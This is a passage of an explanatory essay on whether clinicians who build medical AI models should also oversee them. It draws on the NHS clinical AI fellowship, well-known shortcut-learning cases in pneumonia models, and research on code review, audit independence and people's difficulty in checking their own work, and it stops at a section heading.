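# Domain experts who build AI and also oversee it

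## Clinicians who build AI and what overseeing it involves

A clinician-developer is a practising clinician who also builds or adapts artificial intelligence (AI) models for clinical use, such as models that read scans, estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate or draft letters. Somebody has to judge whether each model works, monitor it once doctors rely on it and withdraw it if it does harm. Clinician-developers seem well suited to this oversight because they understand both the patients and the software, but some of the models they would oversee are their own. A similar difficulty arises with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because the companies that make them employ doctors and other specialists both to improve the models and to test them.

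### The NHS fellowship

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) trains clinicians to build and oversee AI through its Fellowship in Clinical AI, run by a team at Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London. Fellows spend two days a week on the programme for 12 months and the rest of the week in their ordinary posts. They "directly develop, deploy, and evaluate clinical AI models", according to *Clinical AI Curriculum* (Deng, Ruta and colleagues, 2024). Each fellow joins a project at an NHS site, under a supervisor who gives at least an hour a week, and takes monthly workshops and online courses in statistics, machine learning and programming. By the end, fellows should be able to train and tune a model, measure its errors and biases, set up monitoring after deployment, and understand how users' cognitive biases affect their use of its output. The learning objectives don't cover conflicts of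 interest or judging one's own work, though they do include winning over hospital leaders and supporting "internal champions for change".

The fellowship's first cohort, in 2022–23, had 11 trainee clinicians. Fletcher (2024), in *Scaling up a Clinical AI Fellowship*, counted 30 in the third cohort, and over the same period the programme grew from two regions to ten. Public Services Delivery Scotland, which helps Scottish clinicians take part, announced the fourth cohort's graduation in July 2026 and the fifth cohort's start that August. Its *Applications* page covers another intake, due to start in August 2027.

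Recent descriptions of the programme put less weight on building. For the fourth cohort, NHS Fellowship in Clinical AI's *Fellowship Role Description* lists the work as deployment, maintenance and evaluation, opens the posts to nurses, pharmacists, optometrists and others besides doctors, and lists coding experience as desirable but not required. NHS ConfedExpo's exhibition listing, *NHS Fellowship in Clinical AI*, also mentions only deploying and evaluating. But in an interview with King's Health Partners (2026), the fellowship's director described work across the whole life of an AI system, "from building the algorithms to rigorous post-market surveillance".

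The first cohort was just as mixed. In Health Innovation Network's evaluation of it, *Fellowship in Clinical AI* (2023), one fellow described writing an algorithm more or less alone, with a coding mentor only in the last two or three months. Another's project needed no code and consisted of protocols and governance documents. Some fellows labelled images for models that other people were building, and some never reached deployment or monitoring. So whether a fellow is a clinician-developer depends on the project.

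The evaluators wanted to know what the fellows had experienced and learned, how the year had affected their careers, what the host hospitals had gained and how to improve the programme. They held five focus groups that together included all eleven fellows, interviewed three fellows individually and seven of the nine supervisors, sent project staff a feedback form and reviewed project documents. The evidence on learning therefore comes largely from what fellows and supervisors said. One fellow estimated that their understanding had grown by 3000%. Another felt able to design and run a clinical trial of an AI tool, and may well have been right. But the evaluation did not test how many known faults the fellows could find in a model, and it had no comparison group of clinicians who had not done the fellowship. A direct test of clinician-developers as overseers would need both the fault-finding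 task and the comparison group.

The evaluation had other purposes, including justifying funding beyond the second cohort. Fletcher calls it an independent review. The Health Innovation Network was outside the programme, but one of the fellowship's two founding bodies commissioned the work and both helped set its questions, so even here "independent" needs qualifying.

Fellows reported, among other outcomes, that they were more confident in advocating for clinical AI. One said they often dealt with "AI sceptical clinicians" and valued being able to bring them along. Fellows, supervisors and programme staff all stressed that the programme should produce people who help AI spread through the health service. This is a reasonable aim for a service that adopts technology slowly, but it is in tension with oversight, because an overseer must sometimes argue that a hospital should not use a tool.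 None of the evaluation's seven questions covered whether fellows had become more prepared to do that.

In *How should we train clinicians for artificial intelligence in healthcare?*, Misra, Keane and Hogg (2024) combine both duties in one role, the "clinical champion". This person sets the vision for AI in a specialty, raises clinical needs and risks, and brings in technical and operational expertise, starting at least two years before a tool goes live. They warn that clinical champions are so scarce that AI vendors may hire them away.

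### Other ways into building

The NHS fellowship is one of several routes into clinical AI. The United States has the AIM-AHEAD consortium's CLINAQ fellowship, and fellowships in clinical informatics, the medical specialty concerned with health information systems, also lead physicians into the field. Companies run programmes too, including Doximity, an American online network for physicians. In Britain, T-Pro, a supplier of clinical documentation software, offers clinicians a part-time year inside the company, leading projects on documentation and patient care, according to Digital Health News' *Clinical AI fellowships to bring clinicians and industry together*. T-Pro is also paying for two places in the NHS fellowship's fifth cohort.

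Since 2025, clinicians have been able to build software without a fellowship or even much knowledge of programming. In *Vibe coding for clinicians*, Ong, Livingstone and colleagues (2026) describe how a clinician explains the desired program in ordinary language to a large language model, which writes the code. The clinician then runs it, reports errors and asks for changes, repeating the process until the tool works as intended. Many of these tools contain no AI model, so their makers are borderline cases of experts who build AI. The same problem of who checks the tool still arises, and beginners may be badly placed to see it. Ong and colleagues warn that beginners can feel confident in a program while hidden defects accumulate.

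They propose matching the checking to the risk. For a personal tool that uses no patient data and doesn't affect clinical decisions, the developer's own testing is the main safeguard. A tool for a whole team, such as a scheduling program, needs a second person to review its logic and a named person to maintain it. A tool that faces patients, handles identifiable data or could directly influence a clinical decision needs formal validation and a review by the institution before anyone uses it in practice.

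Patients with certain eye diseases receive injections into the eye every 4 to 16 weeks, and the doctor lengthens or shortens the gap according to the state of the eye. A web calculator, which took less than fifteen minutes to build, works out the weeks and days since the last injection and saves about 30 seconds a patient. Under their scheme, Ong and colleagues class it as a personal tool, which needs no checker besides its builder. This is probably harmless because the sum is simple. Still, the doctor uses the result to decide when the next injection is due, so the tool seems to have some bearing on a clinical decision. And because the scheme is a guide for clinicians who build, the builder will often decide how much checking a tool needs. Another of their examples, a calendar of eyedrops for patients recovering from cataract surgery, began as a team tool and is moving towards the strictest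 category as its makers prepare to offer it to patients. They plan an institutional review before the pilot.

### Four tasks of oversight

Oversight covers several jobs that call for different skills, and one project from the fellowship's curriculum illustrates them. The project aims to build a model that helps doctors diagnose fractures of the scaphoid, a small bone on the thumb side of the wrist, from the X-ray alone. Some of these fractures are occult, meaning that a doctor cannot see them on the X-ray. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can reveal them, but it is not available everywhere.

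Oversight begins with evaluating the system before it is used. The evaluator runs the model on X-rays from patients whose data was not used to train it, and counts the fractures it misses and the uninjured wrists it flags as fractured. A harder test, called external validation, uses patients from a hospital that had no part in building the model.

Once the model is in use, someone must also check its individual outputs. For example, if the model's output for a patient's wrist is "no fracture", the doctor on duty has to decide whether to believe it. This takes clinical judgement under time pressure, and usually falls to people who had no part in developing the model.

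Monitoring a model in use means tracking its performance across all its cases over months. A model that did well in testing may do worse after the hospital buys a new X-ray machine or starts to see a different mix of patients. Misra and colleagues call this brittleness, and point out that good performance at one hospital may not last there or carry over to the next. Monitoring therefore requires clinical, operational and technical knowledge.

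Finally, someone must be able to stop the system. This depends less on statistics than on authority and a willingness to disappoint colleagues who have come to like the tool. A person might do one of these four jobs well and another badly, so clinician-developers may make better overseers for some of the jobs but not for others.

### Where builders judge their own work

Deng and colleagues offer the scaphoid fellow a part in designing the model and in cleaning and enriching its data, and then "a key role in validation, deployment and post-deployment feedback", including analysis of the model's performance. At validation the fellow begins self-review, which means judging work one did or helped to do.

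Suppose the fellow cleans the data by removing every X-ray of a wrist in a plaster cast, because the plaster obscures the bone. That may be sensible for training. But if the fellow prepares the test images by the same rule, the test won't measure how the model performs on patients in casts, and the hospital may then use the model on those patients. The fellow isn't being dishonest, because the rule still seems reasonable months later. An outsider might ask why there are no casts, but might also never hear of the rule, which the fellow knows about and could mention.

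The fellow continues to review their own work after deployment. Whoever analyses performance has to decide what counts as a miss. If the model overlooks a fracture and nobody scans it later, the miss will not appear in the figures unless someone looks for it. The fellow reviews individual outputs only if their own clinical shifts include patients with wrist injuries. The project description does not name anyone to decide whether to stop the model.

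Another project on the same list requires much the same skills but involves no self-review, because the fellow who joins will test a product that somebody else built. The hospital is validating a company's lymph node software on more than 1,000 digitised slides, with specialist breast pathologists establishing the right answers. A third project is harder to classify because the hospital is testing a system it helped to develop, although the fellow may have built none of it. Moorfields Eye Hospital worked with Google DeepMind on a system that diagnoses and triages retinal disease, and a fellow there helps to produce the clinical validation needed for regulatory clearance. Independence, which engineers divide into technical, managerial and financial kinds, therefore depends on where people work as well as on what they built.

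Conflict of interest is a separate problem, although it often occurs in the same person. It arises when a secondary interest, such as a financial one, could distort a judgement that someone makes for others. A clinician whose fellowship T-Pro funds would have a conflict if a hospital asked them to choose between T-Pro's documentation software and a competitor's, even if they chose fairly. Nothing in Digital Health News' report suggests that this has happened. Company shares are another common source of conflict. Of Ong and seven colleagues, two declare equity in companies.

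An intellectual interest is a non-financial stake in being right, or in work that has taken a great deal of effort. Health Innovation Network recorded one first-cohort fellow who was glad to be staying on for another year, had "put in so much hard work into getting this off the ground", and was already sure that the project would have a big impact, especially if its hypothesis held. Another regretted that their algorithm was outside their own specialty, because one within it could have built their career. These feelings are ordinary and not discreditable, but anyone who had them would find a poor validation result unwelcome.

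The two problems need different remedies, because disclosure and recusal deal with conflicts of interest reasonably well but would do nothing about the missing casts. People who have built nothing can also have a conflict of interest, such as a hospital manager who owns shares in a vendor.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation when other evidence shows it is wrong, affects even users who have no stake in the system. For example, a patient has fallen on an outstretched hand and feels pain when the doctor presses the hollow at the base of the thumb, a well-known sign of a scaphoid fracture. The doctor would normally splint the wrist and arrange a scan, but sends the patient home because an AI model detects no fracture. A clinician who had helped build the model might remember its weak points and hesitate, or might trust it even more, and only experiments can show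 which is more common.

There are broadly three positions on who should oversee these systems. The first is that builders should oversee their own, because they know best how those systems fail. The scaphoid fellow would then validate the wrist model. The second is that outsiders should do it, because builders bring their assumptions and their stake in success to the checking. The hospital would then bring in someone from outside. The third is that builders may check any system except their own, which keeps their expertise but avoids self-review. The scaphoid fellow could then test the lymph node software while the pathology fellow tested the wrist model.

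## The case for oversight by the people who built the system

The argument for letting builders oversee their own systems rests on what they know and what they have access to. It runs as follows:

1. The worst faults in a clinical AI system lie in its data, in its labels (the answers that the model learns to reproduce) and in the way a hospital uses it, where an accuracy score may not reveal them.
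2. Seeing these faults takes clinical and technical knowledge together.
3. The builder has most of that knowledge, and has access to the data, code and staff needed to use it.
4. The builder should therefore oversee the system.

Most of the premises for this case come from organisations that want more clinicians to work on AI. Health Education England's *Topol Review* (2019), which the cardiologist Eric Topol led at the request of the British health secretary, recommended more NHS posts in which clinicians and technologists have protected time to "design, implement and use" AI. Deng and colleagues cite that recommendation to show the need for their fellowship. They argue that the NHS cannot rely on AI experts alone and needs clinicians with AI expertise as "the bridge to clinical insights and implementation". In the interview with King's Health Partners, the fellowship's director called such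 people a "dual-domain workforce".

The World Medical Association (WMA), an international federation of doctors' organisations, comes closer to the conclusion that the people who built a system should oversee it. Its *Best Practices in Medical AI Development* (2025), a summary of a webinar and not a policy statement, lists several jobs for clinicians on the development team. They supply medical knowledge, act as "gatekeepers for patient safety", judge whether the technology fits and argue for its ethical use. According to the summary, technologists often misunderstand medical care; one chief executive assumed that a doctor could deal with a urinary tract infection in under a minute. The summary also suggests that clinicians judge whether a tool is ready by asking themselves if they would use it for a family member. That question suits a clinician who is new to the tool, but someone who has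 spent a year building it may answer yes too easily.

None of these sources concludes that builders should have the final say over their own systems. In a separate recommendation, the Topol Review even called for courses to train more specialists in evaluating and regulating digital technologies. The full argument therefore depends on its premises, and the usual evidence for them is two well-known faults in medical AI.

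### The model that learned that asthma was protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several American institutions trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. They hoped hospitals could use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate model was a neural network. On one of the project's datasets it scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

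The researchers also trained a less accurate system that learned readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors believe the opposite, but the rule matched the records. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The data covered each patient's history, examination, blood tests and X-ray but not the treatment that followed, so the benefit of intensive care looked like a benefit of asthma. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit might have sent home patients with asthma, whose low death rate depended on being admitted.

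The accuracy score could not reveal this, because the test patients came from the same records as the training patients and had received the same kind of care. Those with asthma also died less often, so a model that rated them as low risk was usually right. Making the model safer would, if anything, have lowered its score. External validation would probably not have helped either, since doctors at other hospitals also treat asthma patients with pneumonia urgently. The score measured how well the model predicted deaths under existing care, but the hospitals needed to know who would die if they changed that care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) says the same model would suit an insurer, who only wants to forecast deaths among patients who receive the usual care. Whether the asthma rule is a fault depends on the planned use, which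 someone given only the data and the scores would not know.

This case supports the premise that serious faults can go unnoticed in data and workflow. It gives less support to the idea that one person must have both kinds of knowledge. As Caruana tells it, the people training the models noticed the rule, and "You don't need a background in medicine to question this rule." They raised it at the next project meeting, where the doctors worked out the explanation. Someone had to find the rule odd and someone else had to know how hospitals treat asthma, but they only needed to meet and discuss it. They also needed a model they could read, because the neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern but nobody could see it there.

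The team decided not to use the neural network on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they feared similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care and so looked safer than they were. The researchers chose logistic regression instead because they could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it. This is good evidence for trusting builders, because the team rejected its own most accurate model before it reached a patient. That decision was easier for them than it would be for many builders, though, because they were comparing several methods in a research project and had a substitute ready. A company with one product, or a fellow with one project, has much more to lose.

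About twenty years later Caruana went back to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a new kind of model on it. Each part of this model can be drawn as a graph showing how predicted risk changes with, say, age or temperature. The model scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two others that the original team had not recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, probably for the same reason as asthma. The researchers investigated a strange shape in the heart rate graph and discovered that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever prepared it had entered normal rates as zero.

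The original builders knew the data well and could consult doctors, but they still missed faults much like the one they had already found. They lacked a readable model accurate enough to pick up the other patterns. A defender of builders can fairly reply that one of them remembered the asthma rule and came back to look.

### The X-ray models that recognised the hospital

The other case concerns models that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied whether such models work in hospitals that supplied none of the training images. They rebuilt CheXNet, another group's published model, and trained versions of it on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They then tested each version on new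 images from those two hospitals and from a hospital network in Indiana.

The version trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 in Indiana. It also scored much lower within each source, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The combined score was higher because the two places had very different rates of pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. A model that can identify where an X-ray comes from can therefore rank most Mount Sinai images above most NIH images and usually be right, without finding anything in the lungs. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861.

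The team also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. The clues included the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, which look different at different hospitals. Mahmood (2021) remarks that these tokens were obvious "in hindsight". But the network did not depend on them, since most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital.

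To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each source, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When both sources had a rate of 5%, the model scored 0.739 on new images from those sources and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the score on new images from the same sources rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The imbalance made the model look better at the hospitals that supplied its training images while making it worse elsewhere.

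The drop in performance showed up in external validation, which anyone with the Indiana images could have run without knowing how the model worked. Explaining the drop took more knowledge and more access, and people inside a hospital have more of that access. At Mount Sinai, the team could find out which department had taken many of the X-rays. A network separated the images of ward patients from those of emergency patients without a single error, and the ward patients had more pneumonia. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues also knew that their own labelling program counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which may partly explain Mount Sinai's high rate. For the NIH images, they could not even tell whether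 a portable machine had taken each X-ray, because the public dataset left this out.

External validation would miss some shortcuts, and finding these takes clinical knowledge. In a blog post about the work, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, Zech examined heatmaps, which show how much each area of an image raised or lowered the prediction. One patient had an enlarged heart, and the heatmap was correctly bright over the heart, but it was also bright over the word "PORTABLE" and the marker for the patient's left side. Technicians bring a portable machine to the bedside when a patient is too ill to go to the X-ray department, so portable X-rays more often show serious disease. Hospitals everywhere do this, so a model that relied on the word might do well in all of them. But it would be of little use to the doctor, who ordered a portable X-ray because the patient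 was very ill and now wants to know what the lungs and heart look like.

Both sides of the debate can claim this case. In *The New Gravity*, Akbarialiabad, Grada and colleagues (2026) use it to argue that exposing such faults requires independent evaluators with a mandate to look for them, although they welcome collaboration between those evaluators and industry. Zech and colleagues were independent of the group that designed CheXNet and had no evident stake in its success. But they had trained the versions they tested, and several worked in clinical departments. They also added the comparison with ranking by hospital alone only after outsiders had reviewed their analysis. The case fits best with the position that builders may check any system but their own, because it shows how useful a builder's skills are but not that the evaluator must have built the system in question.

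### What code review suggests about familiarity

Research on software gives some idea of how much familiarity with a system helps in general, which two cases cannot show. In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change to a program and comments on it before it is added. Researchers can compare reviewers who know that part of the program well with reviewers who have never seen it.

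In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) investigated what makes a code review comment useful to developers at Microsoft. They then built a program to separate useful comments from the rest and used it to classify comments from the company's reviews. Reviewers with earlier experience of a file made more useful comments on it. Microsoft researchers quoted on the blog Entropic Thoughts reported that reviewers who had never seen a part of the program before made useful comments only 33% of the time. This rose to about 67% by their third review of the same part, and by the fourth it matched the project's long-term average.

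Other results are less clear. *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience* (2018) divided reviewers into four groups by their experience with the file. Usefulness did not rise steadily with experience. Of the most experienced group's 286 comments, 160 (56%) were useful. The least experienced group made 136 useful comments. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) describes another study in which experience with the specific file made no significant difference and general programming experience helped most.

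A review comment can also be rated useful without identifying a defect. The person who wrote the code often makes that judgment, and a remark about layout can count as much as one about a serious bug. Turzo and Bosu cite earlier studies in which code authors marked between 20% and 44% of reviews as not useful, and some of those reviews may have been correct but unwelcome.

In an older study described in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), Porter and colleagues found that reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found, while changing the review procedure made almost no difference. In another, summarised in *Leveraging Reviewer Experience*, Thongtanunam and colleagues found that parts of a program were more likely to have defects if their reviewers lacked experience of both writing and reviewing code. This was a correlation,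 and neglected parts of a program may have both inexperienced reviewers and more bugs.

The studies make it likely that knowing a system helps people check it, though general skill may matter as much. They give little support to self-review, because none of the reviewers were checking their own changes. A programmer who knows the file and reviews a colleague's work is more like a second member of the scaphoid team than like the fellow who cleaned the data. The Microsoft figures also suggest that a newcomer can catch up after three or four reviews. Learning the history of a medical dataset may take longer, but an outside evaluator could still get to know the system fairly soon.

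### What builders know and what they expect

Builders also know what they intended a system to do, which can keep them from noticing what it actually does. Zech at first found his heatmap of the enlarged heart encouraging, because the model was using the heart, and he noticed the bright edges only on a second look. A builder who was keen to finish might not have looked again. Builders can overlook problems in their data in the same way. Zech and colleagues did not realise that Mount Sinai's departments used different scanners until they went through the images by hand, although the differences were plain once they looked.

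*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes another case in which researchers' expectations were wrong. Their models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. The researchers had expected a dataset from a single region to contain fewer misleading clues, but models trained on such a dataset also did well on its own images and badly on others. They were looking for shortcuts and still guessed wrongly about where they would be. A defender of builders could rightly say that outsiders have mistaken expectations too. But an outsider's expectations are less likely to match those that shaped the system, and psychologists have tested whether people are especially prone to miss their own errors.

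The case also depends on how much of the necessary knowledge only the builder has. Any hospital doctor knows why a patient has a portable X-ray. Anyone trained in statistics could work out why pooling two hospitals with different pneumonia rates inflates the score. The radiology department knows which scanners it owns. Only the builder knows the choices made in building the model, such as the scaphoid fellow's rule for removing wrists in plaster casts. Builders can write much of this down, and *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection* calls for researchers to report routinely how they assembled their data, so that other experts can predict where the shortcuts are.

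Defenders reply that people write down only what they think somebody will need. The plaster cast rule might seem too obvious to mention, and so may once have the fact that zero meant a normal heart rate. This is a good reason to question builders in person rather than rely on their documents. It is a weaker reason to have builders do the checking, because a builder who thought the rule too obvious to record would probably also think it too obvious to test.

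Many builders also lack clinical knowledge. According to *Fostering Multidisciplinary Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Education*, only about 28% of published studies that develop AI models for health care involve clinicians, and those clinicians often contribute little. The argument from knowledge is therefore stronger for clinician-developers than for most other builders. But a team may do as well as one person with both kinds of training. *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* describes a collaborative model in which doctors and designers keep their separate expertise and learn enough of each other's to discuss how an algorithm works and where it may fail. The meeting about the asthma rule went much like this.

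Clinician-developers do have one advantage over such a team. They can tell which oddities are worth raising at a meeting. Anyone might question the asthma rule, but in one of Zech's other examples, the model gave a patient a relatively high risk of pneumonia while treating two of the most suspicious areas of the right lung as evidence against it. The prediction looked reasonable, so a programmer who could not read X-rays would have had no reason to ask a doctor about it.

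### From knowledge to authority

If the builder knows the most about a system, whoever oversees it needs that knowledge, but they could get it by asking the builder. Courts hear expert witnesses without letting them decide the case. A hospital committee could likewise require the builder to explain the system, answer questions and hand over the data, while keeping the decision for itself.

An independent committee that understands little about the model may not know what to ask and may accept whatever the builder tells it, in which case the builder is deciding anyway. Independent people with the right skills are also scarce, so a small hospital may have to choose between oversight by the builder and no oversight at all. Monthly checks by the builder are better than none. Some researchers also say that developers get better results from their own systems because they implement them more faithfully,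 which would be another reason to keep them closely involved.

These objections apply most strongly to monitoring, which continues for months and depends on local detail. A builder who works on the wards may hear about a new X-ray machine before it shows up in any statistics. The objections are weaker for the decision to start using a model. A hospital makes that decision once and can usually delay it until it finds somebody else to review the evidence.

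The argument from knowledge supports letting the builder act alone only when the decision is to stop a model. The builder may be the first to see that something is wrong, and making them wait for a committee could harm patients. A hospital could therefore let the builder switch a model off without anyone's permission, but require someone else's agreement to keep it running after a serious fault or to switch it back on. Under this arrangement, the researchers who gave up their neural network in the 1990s would have needed nobody's approval, but a builder who wanted to keep using such a network would have had to persuade a colleague who hadn't worked on it.

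## The case for independent checking, and how engineering arranges it

People tend to miss errors in their own work that they would notice in someone else's. They may also have reasons not to look very hard, since a fault found late can set their work back by months or lose them a colleague's goodwill. Good intentions don't solve either problem, because an honest person who has made a wrong assumption usually doesn't know it is wrong. This is the case for having somebody else judge the system, however able and honest the builder is. Auditors and engineers have worked under rules requiring independent checks for decades, so there is some experience of what independence involves and what its drawbacks are.

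### The self-review threat in auditing

An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. If the auditor's own firm installed the software that produced the accounts, the auditor would be judging the firm's work. Accountants call this a self-review threat. The *Handbook of the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, 2025) defines it as the threat that an accountant "will not appropriately evaluate the results of a previous judgment" that the accountant or anyone else in the firm made and on which the present work relies.

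This definition doesn't depend on money or dishonesty. The code treats money separately, as a self-interest threat, and lists three other threats. An accountant may promote a client's position too hard (advocacy), become too accepting of a client's work after a long relationship (familiarity) or give way to pressure (intimidation). A clinician who champions an AI tool for two years and then evaluates it could face most of these threats at once. A colleague from the same department who took over the evaluation would avoid some of them, but perhaps not familiarity.

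IESBA's *Revisions to the Non-Assurance Services Provisions of the Code* (2021) requires a firm to check for a self-review threat before it accepts non-audit work from a company it audits. The threat exists if the results of that work might feed into the accounts or the controls over them, and the firm's auditors will then evaluate or rely on the work. For a small private company, the firm may be able to give the work to staff outside the audit team or have someone uninvolved review it. For a public interest entity, such as a listed company or bank, IESBA considers no safeguard sufficient, so the firm must refuse the work. ICAEW's *Provision of non-assurance services*, from the accountants' professional body for England and Wales, describes this as a new general prohibition. It applies however small the sums are, and it covers designing, installing or monitoring an IT system that feeds the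 accounts.

The scaphoid fellow would meet both parts of the test, because the plaster cast rule shapes both the model and its test images.

As an exception to the accountants' ban, auditors who find a mistake during an audit may advise the company on how to correct it. This lets the people who best understand the mistake speak up, but it also means that next year's auditors will partly be reviewing their own advice. IESBA also allows the client to negotiate and pay the checker's fee, as usually happens in assurance work, though its code acknowledges that this creates a self-interest threat. Firms must assess the threat and reduce it if necessary, but they may still take the money. Accountants therefore have much stricter rules about checking their own firm's work than about who pays for the checking.

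### Why disclosure is not enough

Under the code, an accountant who faces a serious threat can remove its cause, apply a safeguard that reduces the threat to an acceptable level, or give up the work. The code does not list telling the client about the threat as an option.

Disclosure would not reveal the missing plaster casts, and it may not even deal with the financial interests that people usually disclose. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), some participants estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) proposes two explanations. Advisers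 may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount the advice, or because they feel that a fair warning has given them permission to be biased. A direct replication also found that disclosure made advisers exaggerate more.

Clinicians may react differently. Sah's *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias as well as increase it, because it reminded advisers of the norms they thought applied. Those who believed that clients should come first gave less biased advice, while those who thought self-interest was normal gave more biased advice. A doctor advising a patient has a strong norm of putting the patient first, but it is less clear which norm a doctor follows when presenting a year's work to a hospital committee deciding whether to buy or keep the tool.

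The coin experiments also differ from model validation in that the advisers had a fairly good idea of the right answer and could choose to depart from it. A builder who believes in a faulty model is not deliberately exaggerating, so we may learn little from the experiments about how disclosure affects that builder. They are more relevant to vendors and paid advisers.

Somebody also has to act on the disclosure. Bruton and Sacco tested how reviewers assess the financial interests that researchers declare, under conditions modelled on US rules for publicly funded science. The reviewers' own interests, or those of their institutions, tended to influence their assessments. A hospital that has announced an AI programme might likewise be lenient about the evaluator's conflict of interest.

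### Experiments on one's own errors

Much of the case for independence rests on the claim that people are worse at checking their own work. In *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*, Daneman and Stainton (1993) had participants write an essay on student life for 30 minutes. Twenty minutes later, the participants looked for errors such as "The best part of student like is socializing." Some proofread their own essay, some proofread one they had never seen, and others proofread somebody else's after reading an error-free version of it.

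The writers found fewer errors in their own essays than other participants found in unfamiliar ones. But participants who had already read a correct version of someone else's essay found more errors in it than participants who hadn't. Daneman and Stainton repeated the experiment with a two-week gap and concluded that the writers' disadvantage probably came from extreme familiarity with the text, not from having written it. This fits the research on code review, where reviewers who knew a file often made more useful comments on colleagues' changes to it. Familiarity seems to help people check work up to a point, and then to hinder them.

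If familiarity is the problem, a builder could put the model aside for a few weeks before checking it. That might help with slips, such as a mislabelled column, but it would help less with the plaster cast rule. Proofreading experiments test whether people see what is on the page, whereas many faults in clinical models come from reasoning that the builder still accepts.

An experiment on reasoning is therefore more relevant. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues gave 237 people five logic problems and asked them to choose an answer to each and explain why it was right. The participants then saw the problems again, each with an answer and explanation supposedly from someone else, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers presented the participant's own answer and explanation as another person's, and attributed a different answer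 to the participant.

When the researchers later described the swap, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. The participants who did not say so had rejected 56% of their own explanations, including 66% of those for wrong answers and 41% of those for right answers. They judged their explanations better than they had when writing them, and the share with the correct answer rose from 41% to 62%.

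In a second experiment, with 174 people, seeing a problem again barely helped. Participants first gave a quick answer, then had to justify it and could change it. Most kept their first answer, and they were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. But when the swap made their explanations look like another person's, the participants who missed the swap rejected 69% of the explanations for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

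These participants had no financial stake in being right. They earned 70 cents for about ten minutes' work and had held their opinions for only a few minutes. They showed the weakness anyway, and money and reputation probably make it worse for a clinician-developer.

The result has two limitations. First, the main analysis leaves out the people who noticed the swap. They had answered correctly more often, so the figures describe the weaker reasoners. Second, besides changing the apparent author, the swap led participants to believe that they had given a different answer and so disagreed with the explanation. Trouche and colleagues think this disagreement is what matters, and they note that people are also uncritical of other people's arguments when they agree with the conclusion. An outsider who already believed that the wrist model worked might therefore check it no better than the fellow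 would. On this evidence, a hospital should look for an evaluator who has doubts about the model. It should also expect some unfair objections, since the participants also rejected over 40% of their own good explanations.

Another difficulty, seen in experiments, is that software testers mostly check that a program does what its specification says it should. Suppose a specification says that a program accepts ages from 18 to 65. Entering 30 to see it accepted is a confirming test, while entering minus 4 or a word is an attempt to make the program fail. In two experiments reported in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994), testers of varying expertise chose about four times as many confirming tests as tests of the other kind. Expertise and a fuller specification reduced the tendency but did not remove it.

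Later work supports this. In *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994) found the bias in every condition they tried, and it was sometimes stronger when the program contained errors. They also asked testers to think aloud and found that they took their ideas about what to test from the specification. In *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023) combined an original experiment with three replications and found the same preference for confirming tests. Time pressure made it worse, which matters in a fellowship where clinicians have two days a week.

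These studies show that a tester who works from the builder's description of a system will mostly test what the builder had in mind. If the builder describes the wrist model as finding fractures on wrist X-rays, an outsider who reads only that may never test it on a patient in a cast, a child, or a wrist with a metal plate. Bringing in a new person is therefore not enough if that person relies on the builder's idea of what could go wrong. None of the studies compared people who wrote a program with people who hadn't, so they don't show that builders test worse than outsiders.

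### Three kinds of independence

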